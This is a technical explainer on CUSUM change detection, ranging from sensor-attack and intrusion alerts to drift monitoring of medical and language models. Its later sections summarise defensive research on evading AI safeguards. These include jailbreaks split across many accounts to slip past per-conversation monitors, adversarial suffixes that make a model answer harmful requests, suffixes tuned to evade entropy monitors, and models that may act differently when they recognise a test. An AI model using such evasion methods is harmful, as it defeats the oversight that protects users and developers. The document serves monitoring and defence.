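For each sensor, k was the average gap in 10,000 simulated runs without an attack, rounded up. For the production-rate sensor, the average gap was 0.0642 and k was 0.065. Setting k this way is much like setting it to zero in the standard CUSUM, which helps explain why the threshold had to be as high as 50, about 770 times k.

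With the high thresholds, the detector found falsified readings within a couple of hours and raised no false alarms in 1,000 runs of 40 hours each, which is more than four years of simulated operation. With thresholds a tenth as high, it raised 220 false alarms across the three sensors, about one a week.

Cárdenas and colleagues also tested an automatic response that replaces a suspect sensor's readings with the model's predictions after an alarm. The main concern with such a response is the damage it could do when the alarm is false. In their simulations, the pressure after a false alarm never exceeded 2,794 kPa, compared with a maximum of 2,757 kPa in runs without alarms. They recommend the response only as a temporary measure until a person can investigate.

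The results are encouraging, but the reactor is an easy case because its behaviour stays close to the model's predictions. Each run also started afresh and lasted less than two days, so the study doesn't show what happens when a sensor slowly loses its calibration over several months. The gap between the sensor's readings and the model's predictions would then grow without any attack, raising the false-alarm rate.

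Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues applied CUSUM to a water treatment system, alongside a "bad-data" detector, which judges each gap between measured and predicted readings on its own, as a Shewhart chart does. They used the connection between two stages of the process to detect attacks downstream of where they occurred. This idea is useful for other plants because one sensor's false readings may disagree with accurate readings from the next stage.

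An informed adversary can limit its activity to avoid an alarm, so a threshold bounds undetected harm without excluding it.

### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Axelsson illustrates this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a small site that has a few tens of workstations. The site logs a million records a day, or 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of those events are intrusions.

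Suppose a detector catches both intrusions and flags one in a thousand harmless events. Each day it raises about 100 false alerts and two real ones, so about 2% of its alerts are real. The table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates and for a detector that catches 70% of intrusions.

| Harmless events flagged | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real, if it catches every intrusion | Share that are real, if it catches 70% |
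|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms changes these shares much more than catching more of the intrusions does. Almost any team could cope with the detector that raises one false alert a day, but Axelsson worried that a security officer who kept finding nothing would learn to ignore its alerts. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, and relied instead on studies of operators at power stations and other plants. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm when half of its warnings are false.

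His figures for the number of intrusions are guesses, as he says, and at a site under constant attack a larger share of the alerts would be real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to the argument two decades later and concluded that false positives deserve as much analysis as true ones. This is good practical advice because if half of a site's false alerts come from one nightly backup, correcting the expected values once removes all of those alerts.

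Real alerts can also be too numerous to act on. The port-scan test flagged nearly 14,000 sources in one day at the Berkeley laboratory, where Bro had flagged 122. Jung and colleagues presumed that almost all of the sources were worms. The laboratory's automatic blocking system couldn't handle thousands of new blocks a day, so a more sensitive detector was of limited use there without a way to choose which scanners to block.

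### Accumulating evidence before calling an analyst

A team doesn't have to send every flag to a person. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them, which makes the detector pointless. CUSUM is another way to wait, with the advantage that the length of the wait depends on how strong the evidence is.

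Suppose Axelsson's site has 25 user accounts with 4,000 events each per day, and the detector wrongly flags one event in a thousand. If an intruder takes over an account, the detector flags 1% of that account's events from then on. The team runs one CUSUM per account. Each flag adds log(0.01/0.001), or 2.3, to the account's sum, and each unflagged event subtracts about 0.009.

The team will accept one false call to the analyst every ten days, so each account can have one every 250 days, which is an ARL0 of a million events. A threshold of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, is always high enough to meet that target. The average delay in detecting a takeover is then roughly 980 events, or about six hours.

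| | Analyst sees every flag | Analyst sees CUSUM alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False calls | 100 per day | At most 1 per 10 days |
| Average time until the first call after a takeover | 36 minutes | About 6 hours |

The CUSUM cuts false calls by a factor of at least 1,000. The 36 minutes is also less useful than it looks, because the first flag from the stolen account arrives among the day's 100 false ones with nothing to distinguish it.

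The saving depends on an intrusion leaving repeated traces. Axelsson's own intrusions affect one event each, and a single flag adds only 2.3 to a total that has to reach 13.8, so CUSUM would miss nearly all of them. Flags for actions that are serious in themselves, such as someone switching off the logs, should still go to the analyst immediately.

The calculation also assumes that false flags are independent. If a backup job triggers eight false flags in a row every night, the total passes the threshold every night. The team could count each burst from the same cause as one flag, or set the threshold with a block bootstrap.

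### Monitoring across accounts

In the example above, each account has its own stream, so evidence against one user never combines with evidence against another. Language model providers have the same difficulty when someone divides a harmful task among many accounts, because each conversation may look harmless to a monitor that reads only one at a time.

In 2026, researchers measured this gap for cyberattacks carried out by AI agents. They built a distributed attack, which a standard monitor caught only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. They then built a monitor that keeps information from many users' transcripts. It groups related transcripts as they arrive, collects weak evidence of misuse within each group, and occasionally passes a group to a language model that judges whether the accounts are involved.

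This monitor uses clustering rather than CUSUM, but it is relevant because it accumulates weak evidence before taking a more resource-intensive step. In tests on simulated data-centre traffic, it caught distributed attacks 30% earlier than standard monitors and added negligible delay for about 99% of user traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules, because attackers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts.

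Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic became very large, probably because of the base-rate problem, in which more harmless transcripts give more chances for an innocent group to look suspicious. The traffic was also simulated, and real users may resemble one another in ways a simulation leaves out, for example when a whole class of security students works on the same exercise.

Clustering can group related transcripts into streams, and a CUSUM on each cluster's suspicion scores could then signal when the evidence is strong enough to escalate. Going from a thousand clusters to a million, with the same total number of false alarms, would add only 6.9 to each threshold on the log-likelihood scale. The problem would be harder if clusters were chosen because their members look suspicious, since their scores would be high from the start and the usual thresholds would no longer give the intended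 ARL0.

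## Monitoring a deployed model over weeks and months

A deployed model can get worse without anyone attacking it, for example when a hospital replaces a scanner, a new group of users arrives, or a supplier swaps the model without changing the product name. To detect this with a CUSUM, the team needs a stream of measurements that shifts when the model gets worse.

### Choosing the signal

The most direct signal is the model's error rate, which the team can calculate once it has the correct answers, or *true labels*. When these labels arrive late or not at all, the team can use other signals instead.

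| Signal | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors against true labels | When the outcome is known, perhaps weeks later | Recent changes, and errors in cases that nobody labels |
| Proxy scores, such as another model's ratings or the model's own confidence | Immediately | Confident mistakes, and mistakes that the rating model shares |
| Input features, such as image brightness or the topic of a prompt | Before the model answers | A change in the right answer for the same input |
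| Rates of refusal or unsafe output | Immediately | Changes that cancel out |

A chatbot's overall refusal rate can stay nearly constant if it refuses fewer harmful prompts but more harmless ones. Suppose 500 of its 10,000 daily prompts are harmful, and it refuses 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones, for a total of 640 refusals. After an update, it refuses 60% of the harmful prompts and 3.6% of the harmless ones, for a total of 642. A CUSUM on the overall refusal rate stays flat, although the chatbot now answers four times as many harmful prompts. Separate CUSUMs for harmful and harmless prompts would show both changes.

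Input features give the earliest warning but also the most irrelevant alarms, because many changes in the input do no harm. They are most useful alongside an output signal, to help explain its alarms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is working on monitoring both inputs and outputs. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that this is needed because scanners, protocols and patient populations change over time and differ between hospitals.

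If reviewers label only the chatbot responses that a classifier has flagged, they learn how many flags are wrong but nothing about the unsafe responses it missed. They can estimate how many it missed by also labeling a small random sample of unflagged responses.

### What late labels do to the delay

Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The hospital discharges 100 patients a day, and the model is wrong about 10% of them. A CUSUM tuned to detect a rise to 15% with one false alarm a year needs about 410 outcomes to do so. The hospital discharges that many patients in about four days, but the alarm comes about 34 days after the change because each outcome takes 30 days to confirm.

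Adjusting the threshold can do little to shorten the 30-day wait. But because that wait is already long, a stricter threshold adds relatively little delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer increases the total from 34 days to about 36.

Labels can also arrive in a misleading order. A return is recorded on the day it happens, but a patient who stays away counts as a success only on day 30. Suppose a hospital discharges 100 patients a day and 10% of them return, spread evenly over the month. A monitor that scores outcomes as they arrive receives 10 returns and 90 successes a day. If the hospital then doubles its discharges, daily returns climb towards 20 over the next month, while successes stay at 90 until day 30. Just before then, the apparent return rate is about 18%, although each patient's risk has not changed.

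Scoring patients in order of discharge, after the full 30 days, prevents this error, but the team then ignores bad outcomes it already knows about. CUSUMs for time-to-event data, like those for cancer registries, avoid this problem by using the follow-up available so far.

A team can also chart a proxy that is available quickly alongside the true errors, which take longer to measure because they depend on labels. The proxy chart gives the early warning, and when the labels arrive, the team can use them to check whether the proxy still tracks the errors.

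### The Page–Hinkley test

CUSUM entered the software for *concept drift*, a change in how a model's inputs relate to the right answers, mainly as the Page–Hinkley test. The name joins Page's to that of David Hinkley, a statistician who studied cumulative-sum tests around 1970. The test keeps the sum

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + xₜ − x̄ₜ − k

and raises an alarm when mₜ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than h. Here x̄ₜ is the average of all the measurements up to now. Most software calls the tolerance δ instead of k and the threshold λ instead of h.

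This is CUSUM in its lowest-point form, with a running average in place of a fixed baseline mean. A team can therefore start the test without collecting a baseline, which suits software that has to run on any dataset. As with self-starting CUSUMs, however, the running average can absorb an early shift before the shift triggers an alarm.

Gradual change also takes longer to detect when the baseline is a running average. If the mean rises steadily from the first measurement, the running average rises half as fast. With k at half a standard deviation, the sum starts to climb steadily only once the mean has risen by a full standard deviation, compared with half a standard deviation for a fixed baseline.

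The usual CUSUM formula uses the stream's own units, so a default tolerance and threshold that suit a stream of zeros and ones have a very different effect on response times in milliseconds. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline is the better choice for a safety monitor with a few weeks of clean data.

### The FDA researchers' tests

*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues) tested a fixed-baseline CUSUM on the daily performance of medical models. In the simplest simulation, a performance measure averages 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and then its average drops to 0.83. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

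| k | h | Days to detect the drop | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 26.5 | 404 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 37 | 1,251 |
| 1 | 4 | 184 | 8,197 |
| 1 | 5 | 424 | 62,519 |

The delays in the lower rows are long because of the choice of k. The drop is 0.6 standard deviations, so the usual rule gives k = 0.3. By Siegmund's approximation, k = 0.3 with a threshold of about 12.2 would match the 8,197 days between false alarms and detect the drop in about 39 days instead of 184.

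A second simulation tracked the AUC of a small neural network, which is the chance that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC fell by the same amount, and the detection delays stayed within about 10% of the theoretical values. But with k = 1 and h = 4, false alarms came every 1,038 days, compared with every 8,197 in the first simulation. This is probably because AUC has a longer lower tail than a bell curve, which has little effect on the delay but makes chance runs of low values much more likely to reach the alarm threshold.

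The third test used real mammograms and the winning model from a breast-cancer detection contest. Each simulated day had 100 exams from women without cancer. After 60 days, the researchers put every image through a noise-reduction filter, as a clinic might after a software change. The model's specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears, then rose from 0.837 to 0.876. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, CUSUM detected the rise in 3.1 days, with false alarms 285 days apart. Raising h to 5 increased the detection time to 4.1 days and the time between false alarms to 990 days.

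Specificity can rise because a model flags fewer images of every kind, in which case it clears more healthy women but also misses more cancers. The test can't distinguish this from a real improvement, because the researchers left cancers out on the grounds that they are rare in screening. This rarity is also a problem for a monitor in use. If five women in a thousand have cancer, 100 exams a day include one cancer every two days on average, so a chart of missed cancers gets only one data point for every 200 exams.

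The thousand runs also provide little evidence about other hospitals. Each run used 12,000 of the same 12,800 exams in a new random order, which removes any difference between weekdays, clinics or machines. In a real stream, those differences would increase the scatter and cause more false alarms.

### AIM-CU

*AIM-CU* (Prathapan, 2025), a medical-imaging conference paper, presents a tool that the same group built from the method. The user enters an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the tool returns the CUSUM parameters and estimates how long a chart using them would take to detect a given departure from the target. The user can then upload a file of the model's daily results to see the chart.

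*AIM-CU*, the documentation from the FDA division for imaging and software reliability (DIDSR), says the tool usually runs in seconds on an ordinary computer. The installation includes Knoth's *spc* package, which calculates run lengths for normally distributed data. The AUC simulation is a reason to check the tool's false-alarm rate against stored results before relying on it.

A team still has to supply the target mean and standard deviation, and Prathapan and colleagues list the need for a stable starting period as a limitation of the method. DIDSR states that using the tool does not imply FDA endorsement or give any advantage in regulatory decisions.

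### When a prediction changes the outcome

The hospital examples so far assume that the outcome would have been the same without the model. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, study cases where the model changes the outcome. Their example is an early-warning system for sepsis, whose alerts made doctors quicker to order antibiotics. If the antibiotics work, the patient never develops septic shock, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

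Checking the model only on patients who got no extra treatment is an imperfect remedy, because doctors treat the patients with the highest predicted risk and may do so more often as they come to trust the model. If the model correctly gives 100 patients a 50% risk and another 900 a 5% risk, doctors are more likely to treat the first 100, so the check would leave out more of them.

| Share of high-risk patients that doctors treat | Untreated patients | Untreated patients who fall ill |
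|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 high-risk, 900 low-risk | 70 of 950 (7.4%) |
| 90% | 10 high-risk, 900 low-risk | 50 of 910 (5.5%) |

The illness rate among untreated patients falls by a quarter, although neither the model nor the disease has changed. A CUSUM on this rate, or on the overall error rate or AUC in the same patients, would eventually raise a false alarm.

Within each risk group, though, the illness rate among untreated patients has not changed. Half of those with a predicted risk of 50% still fall ill. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor *calibration*, the match between predicted risk and how often patients with that prediction fall ill. They prove that monitoring only untreated patients is enough if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the choice of whom to treat depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts. The second allows doctors to use unrecorded facts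 as well, provided the resulting bias at each level of predicted risk stays the same over time, because a constant bias cancels out when the chart compares later patients with earlier ones.

#### The score-based CUSUM

An ordinary CUSUM needs the size of the shift in advance. Feng and colleagues replace the log-likelihood ratio with its slope at the point of no change, which statisticians call the *score*. For a yes-or-no outcome and a logistic model, the score is

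(y − p) × z

where y is 1 if the patient fell ill and 0 if not, p is the probability expected under the baseline, and z is whatever the chart tracks. With z fixed at 1, the sum of scores is observed minus expected cases. With z equal to the predicted risk, high-risk patients count for more.

The procedure estimates p from earlier patients only, and updates it as new ones arrive. For every possible starting point, it adds up the scores since then, and the chart shows the total with the largest absolute value. The procedure does not subtract an allowance k from the scores, so the threshold has to allow for random fluctuations in the sum.

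After each patient, a computer repeatedly simulates outcomes for the same patients, assuming no change in risk. It then sets the threshold so that the share of simulated charts that have ever crossed it follows a fixed schedule, reaching, for example, 10% at the end of the monitoring period. This controls the chance of any false alarm during that period, rather than ARL0.

In simulations, the false-alarm rate was too high when there was little clean starting data, and it approached the target as the amount grew. Doctors' trust in the model mattered most when the model failed on high-risk patients. If doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, those patients were missing from the monitored data, and detection took much longer. Feng and colleagues mention withholding the model's advice for some randomly chosen patients, where that is ethical, to recover the missing data.

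Frequent retraining also delayed alarms. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 patients later for a retrained model than for a fixed one. After a small change, fewer than half of the charts for retrained models raised an alarm, often because retraining had already corrected the model, in which case a missing alarm is harmless.

#### Nausea after surgery

Feng and colleagues also ran the chart on past records from a San Francisco hospital. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, and counted patients who got at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. Monitoring began in December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The chart began climbing in May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and raised an alarm late that year.

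They suggest three causes: the pandemic's effect on who had surgery, its effect on patients' health, and a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs. If the change in practice affected which patients got fewer than two drugs, untreated patients may no longer have been a fair sample, and the alarm could reflect prescribing instead of a worse model.

A second model, retrained after every ten patients, raised no alarm. This is weaker evidence for retraining than it appears, because the starting data for the second model's chart extended into the pandemic, and monitoring began only in October 2020, when the first chart had already been rising for five months.

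### Text and images without a chosen score

Each of these charts tracks one number that the team picked in advance. Picking that number is difficult for text, because an update can change a model's answers in ways nobody thought to score. A broad measure of difference covers more of these changes but is less sensitive to each one.

Zhou and colleagues, whose betting method needs only a calibration set from before any change, let the detector work out what to look for as data arrive. At each step it does the following:

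1. Estimate from past observations where the stream may have changed.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the observations after that point from those before it.
3. Score the next observation with the classifier, and subtract the classifier's average score on the calibration set. Call the result r.
4. Multiply every open bet by 1 + 0.5r.

If the classifier scores a new clinical note 0.7 and the calibration notes average 0.5, r is 0.2 and every bet grows by 10%. The detector can change its classifier at any time, because it always chooses the classifier before receiving the observation it bets on. The alarm depends on the sum of all bets, so this is a Shiryaev–Roberts detector rather than a CUSUM.

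#### How little calibration data is enough

The guarantee is exact only as the calibration set becomes very large, so Zhou and colleagues simulated small ones. With 30 calibration observations, the average time to a false alarm was at or above its target in nearly every setting. It fell below the target when there were 10 observations and the target was 10,000.

The method needs more clean data than the 30 calibration observations. The detector also has to collect observations from the stream before it can train a useful classifier, and the experiments allowed 30 for this with reviews and photographs and 75 with clinical notes. In total, a team would need about 60 to 105 observations from before any change. The calibration observations also have to represent normal use, and 30 notes from one quiet week may not.

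#### Three real datasets

The first two tests used real data with artificial shifts added. The share of restaurant reviews that mention ambience rose from 52% to 88%. In seabird photographs, either the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%.

One version of the detector used embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent text or images. Another had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, propose yes-or-no questions about the data and answer them for each observation. The comparison detectors used a fixed measure.

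On the review data, the version with questions was the fastest. It soon settled on questions about ambience, and took only slightly longer than a detector that used the true difference between the old and new data. A fixed detector was slow even when the researchers gave it a description of the real change, because the description was a rather poor match for how reviews differ in the embedding. On the bird data, a combination of the two adaptive versions was fastest.

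The third dataset came from a real deployment at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts notes of rheumatology appointments and doctors correct them. The stream consisted of the doctors' edits, a proxy signal that requires no extra labelling. The supplier updated the model on 25 February 2026, and the test compared notes from the 60 days before the update with those from the 60 days after.

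All the adaptive versions detected the update much sooner than the fixed ones. This time the embedding version and the combination were fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions were slower but more useful afterwards, because they showed that drafts contained less unnecessary material and that doctors removed less of it. This agreed with what the rheumatologists reported.

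Fewer edits can also mean that doctors have stopped reading carefully. Zhou and colleagues name such over-reliance as a possible cause of shifts. A hospital could separate the two explanations by having someone review a sample of signed notes without knowing which version drafted them.

These results are good evidence that an adaptive detector can find changes that a fixed measure misses, but weaker evidence about false alarms on real notes. The researchers tested for false alarms on unchanged streams of reviews and photographs, but only with the versions that don't use a language model. For the version in which a language model proposes questions, they rely on the argument that the model sees only past data when it proposes them. All the scribe streams drew on the same 490 notes around a single update, so they test the detector on only one real change.

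The version with questions cost about $14 per stream of clinical notes, mostly for repeated calls to the language model. It also depends on the provider not changing that model during monitoring, just as the chatbot's flag rate depends on its classifier staying the same.

### Systems that are meant to change

A fixed baseline works for a model that should behave the same from month to month, but some systems are supposed to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that question one another and store the answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time, such as the day's weather. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on those 10 questions.

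To monitor a group of agents, Helm and colleagues repeatedly asked every agent the same questions. They turned the answers into embeddings, reduced the differences between time points to one number per step, and plotted that number on a Shewhart chart. With limits calculated from steps 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned. Calculating the limits from the latest 200 steps instead removed most of these alarms.

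But a moving baseline also hides slow harmful changes, and Helm and colleagues point out that CUSUM does too. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift.

Helm and colleagues expect the same tradeoff for monitors that track each agent separately or have access to the agents' internal workings. A team that knows which questions have permanent answers can still limit the problem by monitoring those questions with a fixed-baseline CUSUM, since learning should never make those answers worse. It could use a moving baseline for the other questions, although slow harmful drift could still go unnoticed there. In the simulation, agents that learned answered the permanent questions almost perfectly, so the fixed-baseline chart would not have raised alarms during normal learning. Helm and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. Their charts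 used later data to calculate each point, so a live version would need a fixed way to place new points.

### Measuring a change in disposition

For a language model, the permanent questions can be about conduct. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses *disposition* to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Its test compares two versions of a model once, so it is not a sequential detector. But it includes a careful measurement of the noise, which a CUSUM on disposition scores would need.

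Each main set contains 30 questions in six wordings, and another model classifies the answers. Kaplan first ran every model twice and compared the two runs. On questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task requires, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% intervals wrongly indicated a difference in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance.

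He calculated from this noise that the smallest change one comparison would detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for a model that already gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more variable answers. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would hardly help, since most of the noise comes from the models' own randomness.

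Repeated testing can find smaller changes. Suppose a team puts the self-interest questions to its live model every week, and the results have a standard deviation of 3 points. A one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 3 gives a false alarm about every 117 weeks and detects a lasting drop of 3 points in about six weeks. Unlike a hospital, the team can also measure its baseline as often as it likes by putting the questions to a saved copy of the original model.

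The weekly tests would have to run under the same conditions. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as large as the drop in this example. Moving to new hardware could therefore set off the alarm.

#### A change that reasoning hid

Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by training two small open models on partly harmful medical advice. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. The table compares versions of this model with one trained only on correct advice.

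| Harmful share of the training data | Change in desired self-interest answers, reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | −5 points |
| 50% | −1 | −15 |
| 75% | −1 | −30 |
| 90% | −9 | −36 |
| 100% | −12 | −43 |

A monitor that tested this model only with reasoning on would have missed a 30-point change. The change could reach users if the operator later shortened the reasoning to save money. The remedy is to monitor a separate stream for each setting in which the model might run.

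An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of conduct, the average changed by less than the noise while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. This result favours running a separate CUSUM for each kind of conduct, with thresholds raised to limit the extra false alarms from using several charts.

Training on correct advice also affected the second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, although Kaplan treats this result as exploratory. Teams that train a model on harmless data for a new task therefore have reason to monitor its refusal rate.

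The results come from two small models and from drift that the researcher caused deliberately. They show that reasoning can hide a change, but not how often this happens in large deployed models. The questions also look like test questions, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in normal use.

### Using an alarm to trigger a review

Companies often have models independently validated before using them for important decisions, but the validation loses its value if the model keeps learning afterwards. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes using a CUSUM to determine when such a model needs a higher level of review.

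The company and the validator would agree on a fixed set of inputs. After every update, the company would measure how much the model's outputs on those inputs had changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions, the same kind of quantity as the D in the delay formula. Nagaraj prefers it to measuring changes in the model's weights, because the size of a weight change may not reflect how much the model's behaviour changes.

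The CUSUM would replace fixed rules of thumb about when to escalate, and would have a stated false-alarm rate. Mathematics and numerical studies support this proposal, but it has no field data from a company that has used it.

Divergence from the previous version measures how much a model changes from one version to the next, not how far it has moved from the version that passed validation. A model that changes and then changes back accumulates as much divergence as one that moves steadily away, and Nagaraj acknowledges that the running total does not measure net drift. A CUSUM would also not flag a model that changes by the same amount every week if its baseline includes that amount. A second chart of divergence from the validated version would cover both cases.

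A company would need to know the run lengths of its own monitor before it could adopt such a trigger. None of these studies reports an ARL0 or a detection delay for a monitor that a frontier AI developer runs on its own models, so they don't show whether any developer has published such figures. An outsider judging a developer's monitor should ask for the ARL0 in days at the actual sampling rate, the detection delay for a shift of a stated size, how long labels take to arrive, and how often the developer resets the baseline.

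## Monitoring a single prompt, response or conversation

A CUSUM can also run within a single request, with one measurement for each token (a word or word fragment that a language model reads or writes), turn of a conversation, or step of an agent's task. The total resets to zero with each new request. An alarm can stop a bad answer while the model is still writing it, which a weekly chart of refusal rates can't do.

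These streams are short, which changes how to interpret a false-alarm rate. Itkin, whose test responses average about 120 tokens, notes that every token is another chance of a false alarm. The table shows how many faultless responses would trigger at least one false alarm, estimated with the geometric approximation.

| ARL0, in tokens | Faultless 120-token responses with a false alarm |
|---|---|
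| 100 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 12,000 | 1% |
| 120,000 | 0.1% |

Even at the last setting, a service that writes a million responses a day would have 1,000 false alarms daily. For short streams, the share of harmless prompts or conversations that raise an alarm is therefore a more useful measure than ARL0. This share depends on the length of the prompts or conversations.

A short stream also leaves little time to measure a baseline, so the baseline usually has to come from other text or other conversations.

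### Adversarial suffixes

Some attacks add machine-optimised text, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing. Filters could catch many early suffixes by their *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is on average according to the model. Newer suffixes read more naturally and can have the same perplexity as ordinary prompts. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) therefore looks for a change partway through the prompt.

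Their stream is the model's uncertainty about the next token as it reads. At each position the model gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is near zero when the model gives one next token almost all the probability, and 2.3 when it splits the probability equally among ten tokens. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the monitor adds almost no computation. But it can't run without access to them, and some commercial services return only text.

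The baseline comes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer puts before every user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues standardise the entropy at each token of the user's message using the median of the system prompt's entropies and their typical distance from that median. CUSUM adds each standardised value, z, to a running total with nothing subtracted, so k = 0. A prompt's score is the highest value the running total reaches.

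The threshold was the one that gave the highest F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the monitor flags). The test set had 1,012 attacks from five families and 1,012 benign prompts with a similar spread of perplexities. On LLaMA-2-7B, the CUSUM reached an F1 of 0.82 and an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The best perplexity filter, which scores a prompt by its most improbable 15-token window, reached an F1 of 0.74 and an AUC of 0.77. Flagging every prompt in this test set would give an F1 of 0.67, so the CUSUM improved on that baseline by 0.15 and the filter by 0.07.

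Alshaalan and Rodrigues also report that 79.6% of the CUSUM's alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the perplexity windows. The CUSUM's remaining alarms (20.4%) were all on benign prompts. Every alarm on an attack prompt came inside the suffix, so the CUSUM locates suffixes better than the 79.6% suggests.

The same numbers, together with the F1, imply that the threshold flagged about 84% of attacks and 22% of benign prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 0.4% of the flagged prompts would be attacks. A threshold tuned for F1 suits the mix of prompts in the test set, here half attacks, and F1 does not measure ARL0. A team should instead set the threshold using its own benign prompts, based on the share of them it can accept being flagged.

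#### A filter in front of a guard model

The monitor raises so many false alarms that it makes more sense as a fast first filter. LLaMA Guard, a language model that judges whether a prompt is safe, takes about half a second per prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran it only when the CUSUM score passed a threshold, using a separate set of 17,297 prompts that included 724 attacks. At the threshold with the best F1, this avoided 22% of calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 17% to the second.

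A higher threshold saved 42% of calls to the first version (7,301 calls, or a little over an hour of computing) with almost the same F1, but it missed about 20 more attacks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attack can do, which F1 doesn't measure. The threshold was also picked after seeing the results on the same prompts, so the saving might be smaller on new prompts.

#### What the accumulation added

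To measure how much the CUSUM contributes whatever the signal, Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared it with a rule that uses only the most extreme token. Accumulating raised the F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 with entropy as the signal, and from 0.73 to 0.87 with the improbability of each actual token. This is good evidence that suffixes leave a weak trace over many tokens. Entropy seems to be the poorer signal, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept it because they could take its baseline from the system prompt.

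The CUSUM's advantage over perplexity windows disappeared when the threshold was set without one attack family and then tested on that family. The CUSUM's average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the windows. These values are low partly because each test had far fewer attacks than benign prompts, but the CUSUM's lead still depends on including similar attacks when setting the threshold. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knows about the monitor could also look for suffixes that keep entropy low.

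### How length raises the total

When k = 0, the total doesn't drift down at baseline, so a long benign prompt is much more likely than a short one to reach the threshold. The table gives approximate chances of a false alarm for independent, normally distributed measurements with an exactly known baseline.

| Tokens in the prompt | k = 0, h = 15 | k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 5% |
| 100 | 21% | 10% |
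| 200 | 50% | 19% |
| 400 | 81% | 34% |

Every CUSUM is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer stream. With k = 0.5, doubling the length roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm, but with k = 0, going from 50 tokens to 100 multiplies it by five.

Results on real prompts may be worse than this because entropy is often skewed, with many predictable tokens and a few very uncertain ones. Median-based z values therefore average above zero in ordinary text, and with k = 0 the total climbs steadily. Alshaalan and Rodrigues do find less drift on benign prompts with k = 0.5 than with k = 0.

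Yet a larger k lowered the F1 on all six models they tested.

| Model | k = −0.5 | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | Best perplexity window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

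One explanation is that the suffixes shift entropy by less than a standard deviation, so subtracting 0.5 removes much of the evidence. Another is that the attack prompts are longer, since each consists of a request plus a suffix. With k = −0.5, the total rises by half a unit per token even at baseline, so the score becomes partly a count of tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the benign prompts on perplexity but not on length, and they didn't test a detector that only counts tokens, so their results are consistent with either explanation.

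Before using this method, a team can compare false alarm rates on short and long benign prompts. If the rates differ a lot, the team can raise k or set a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

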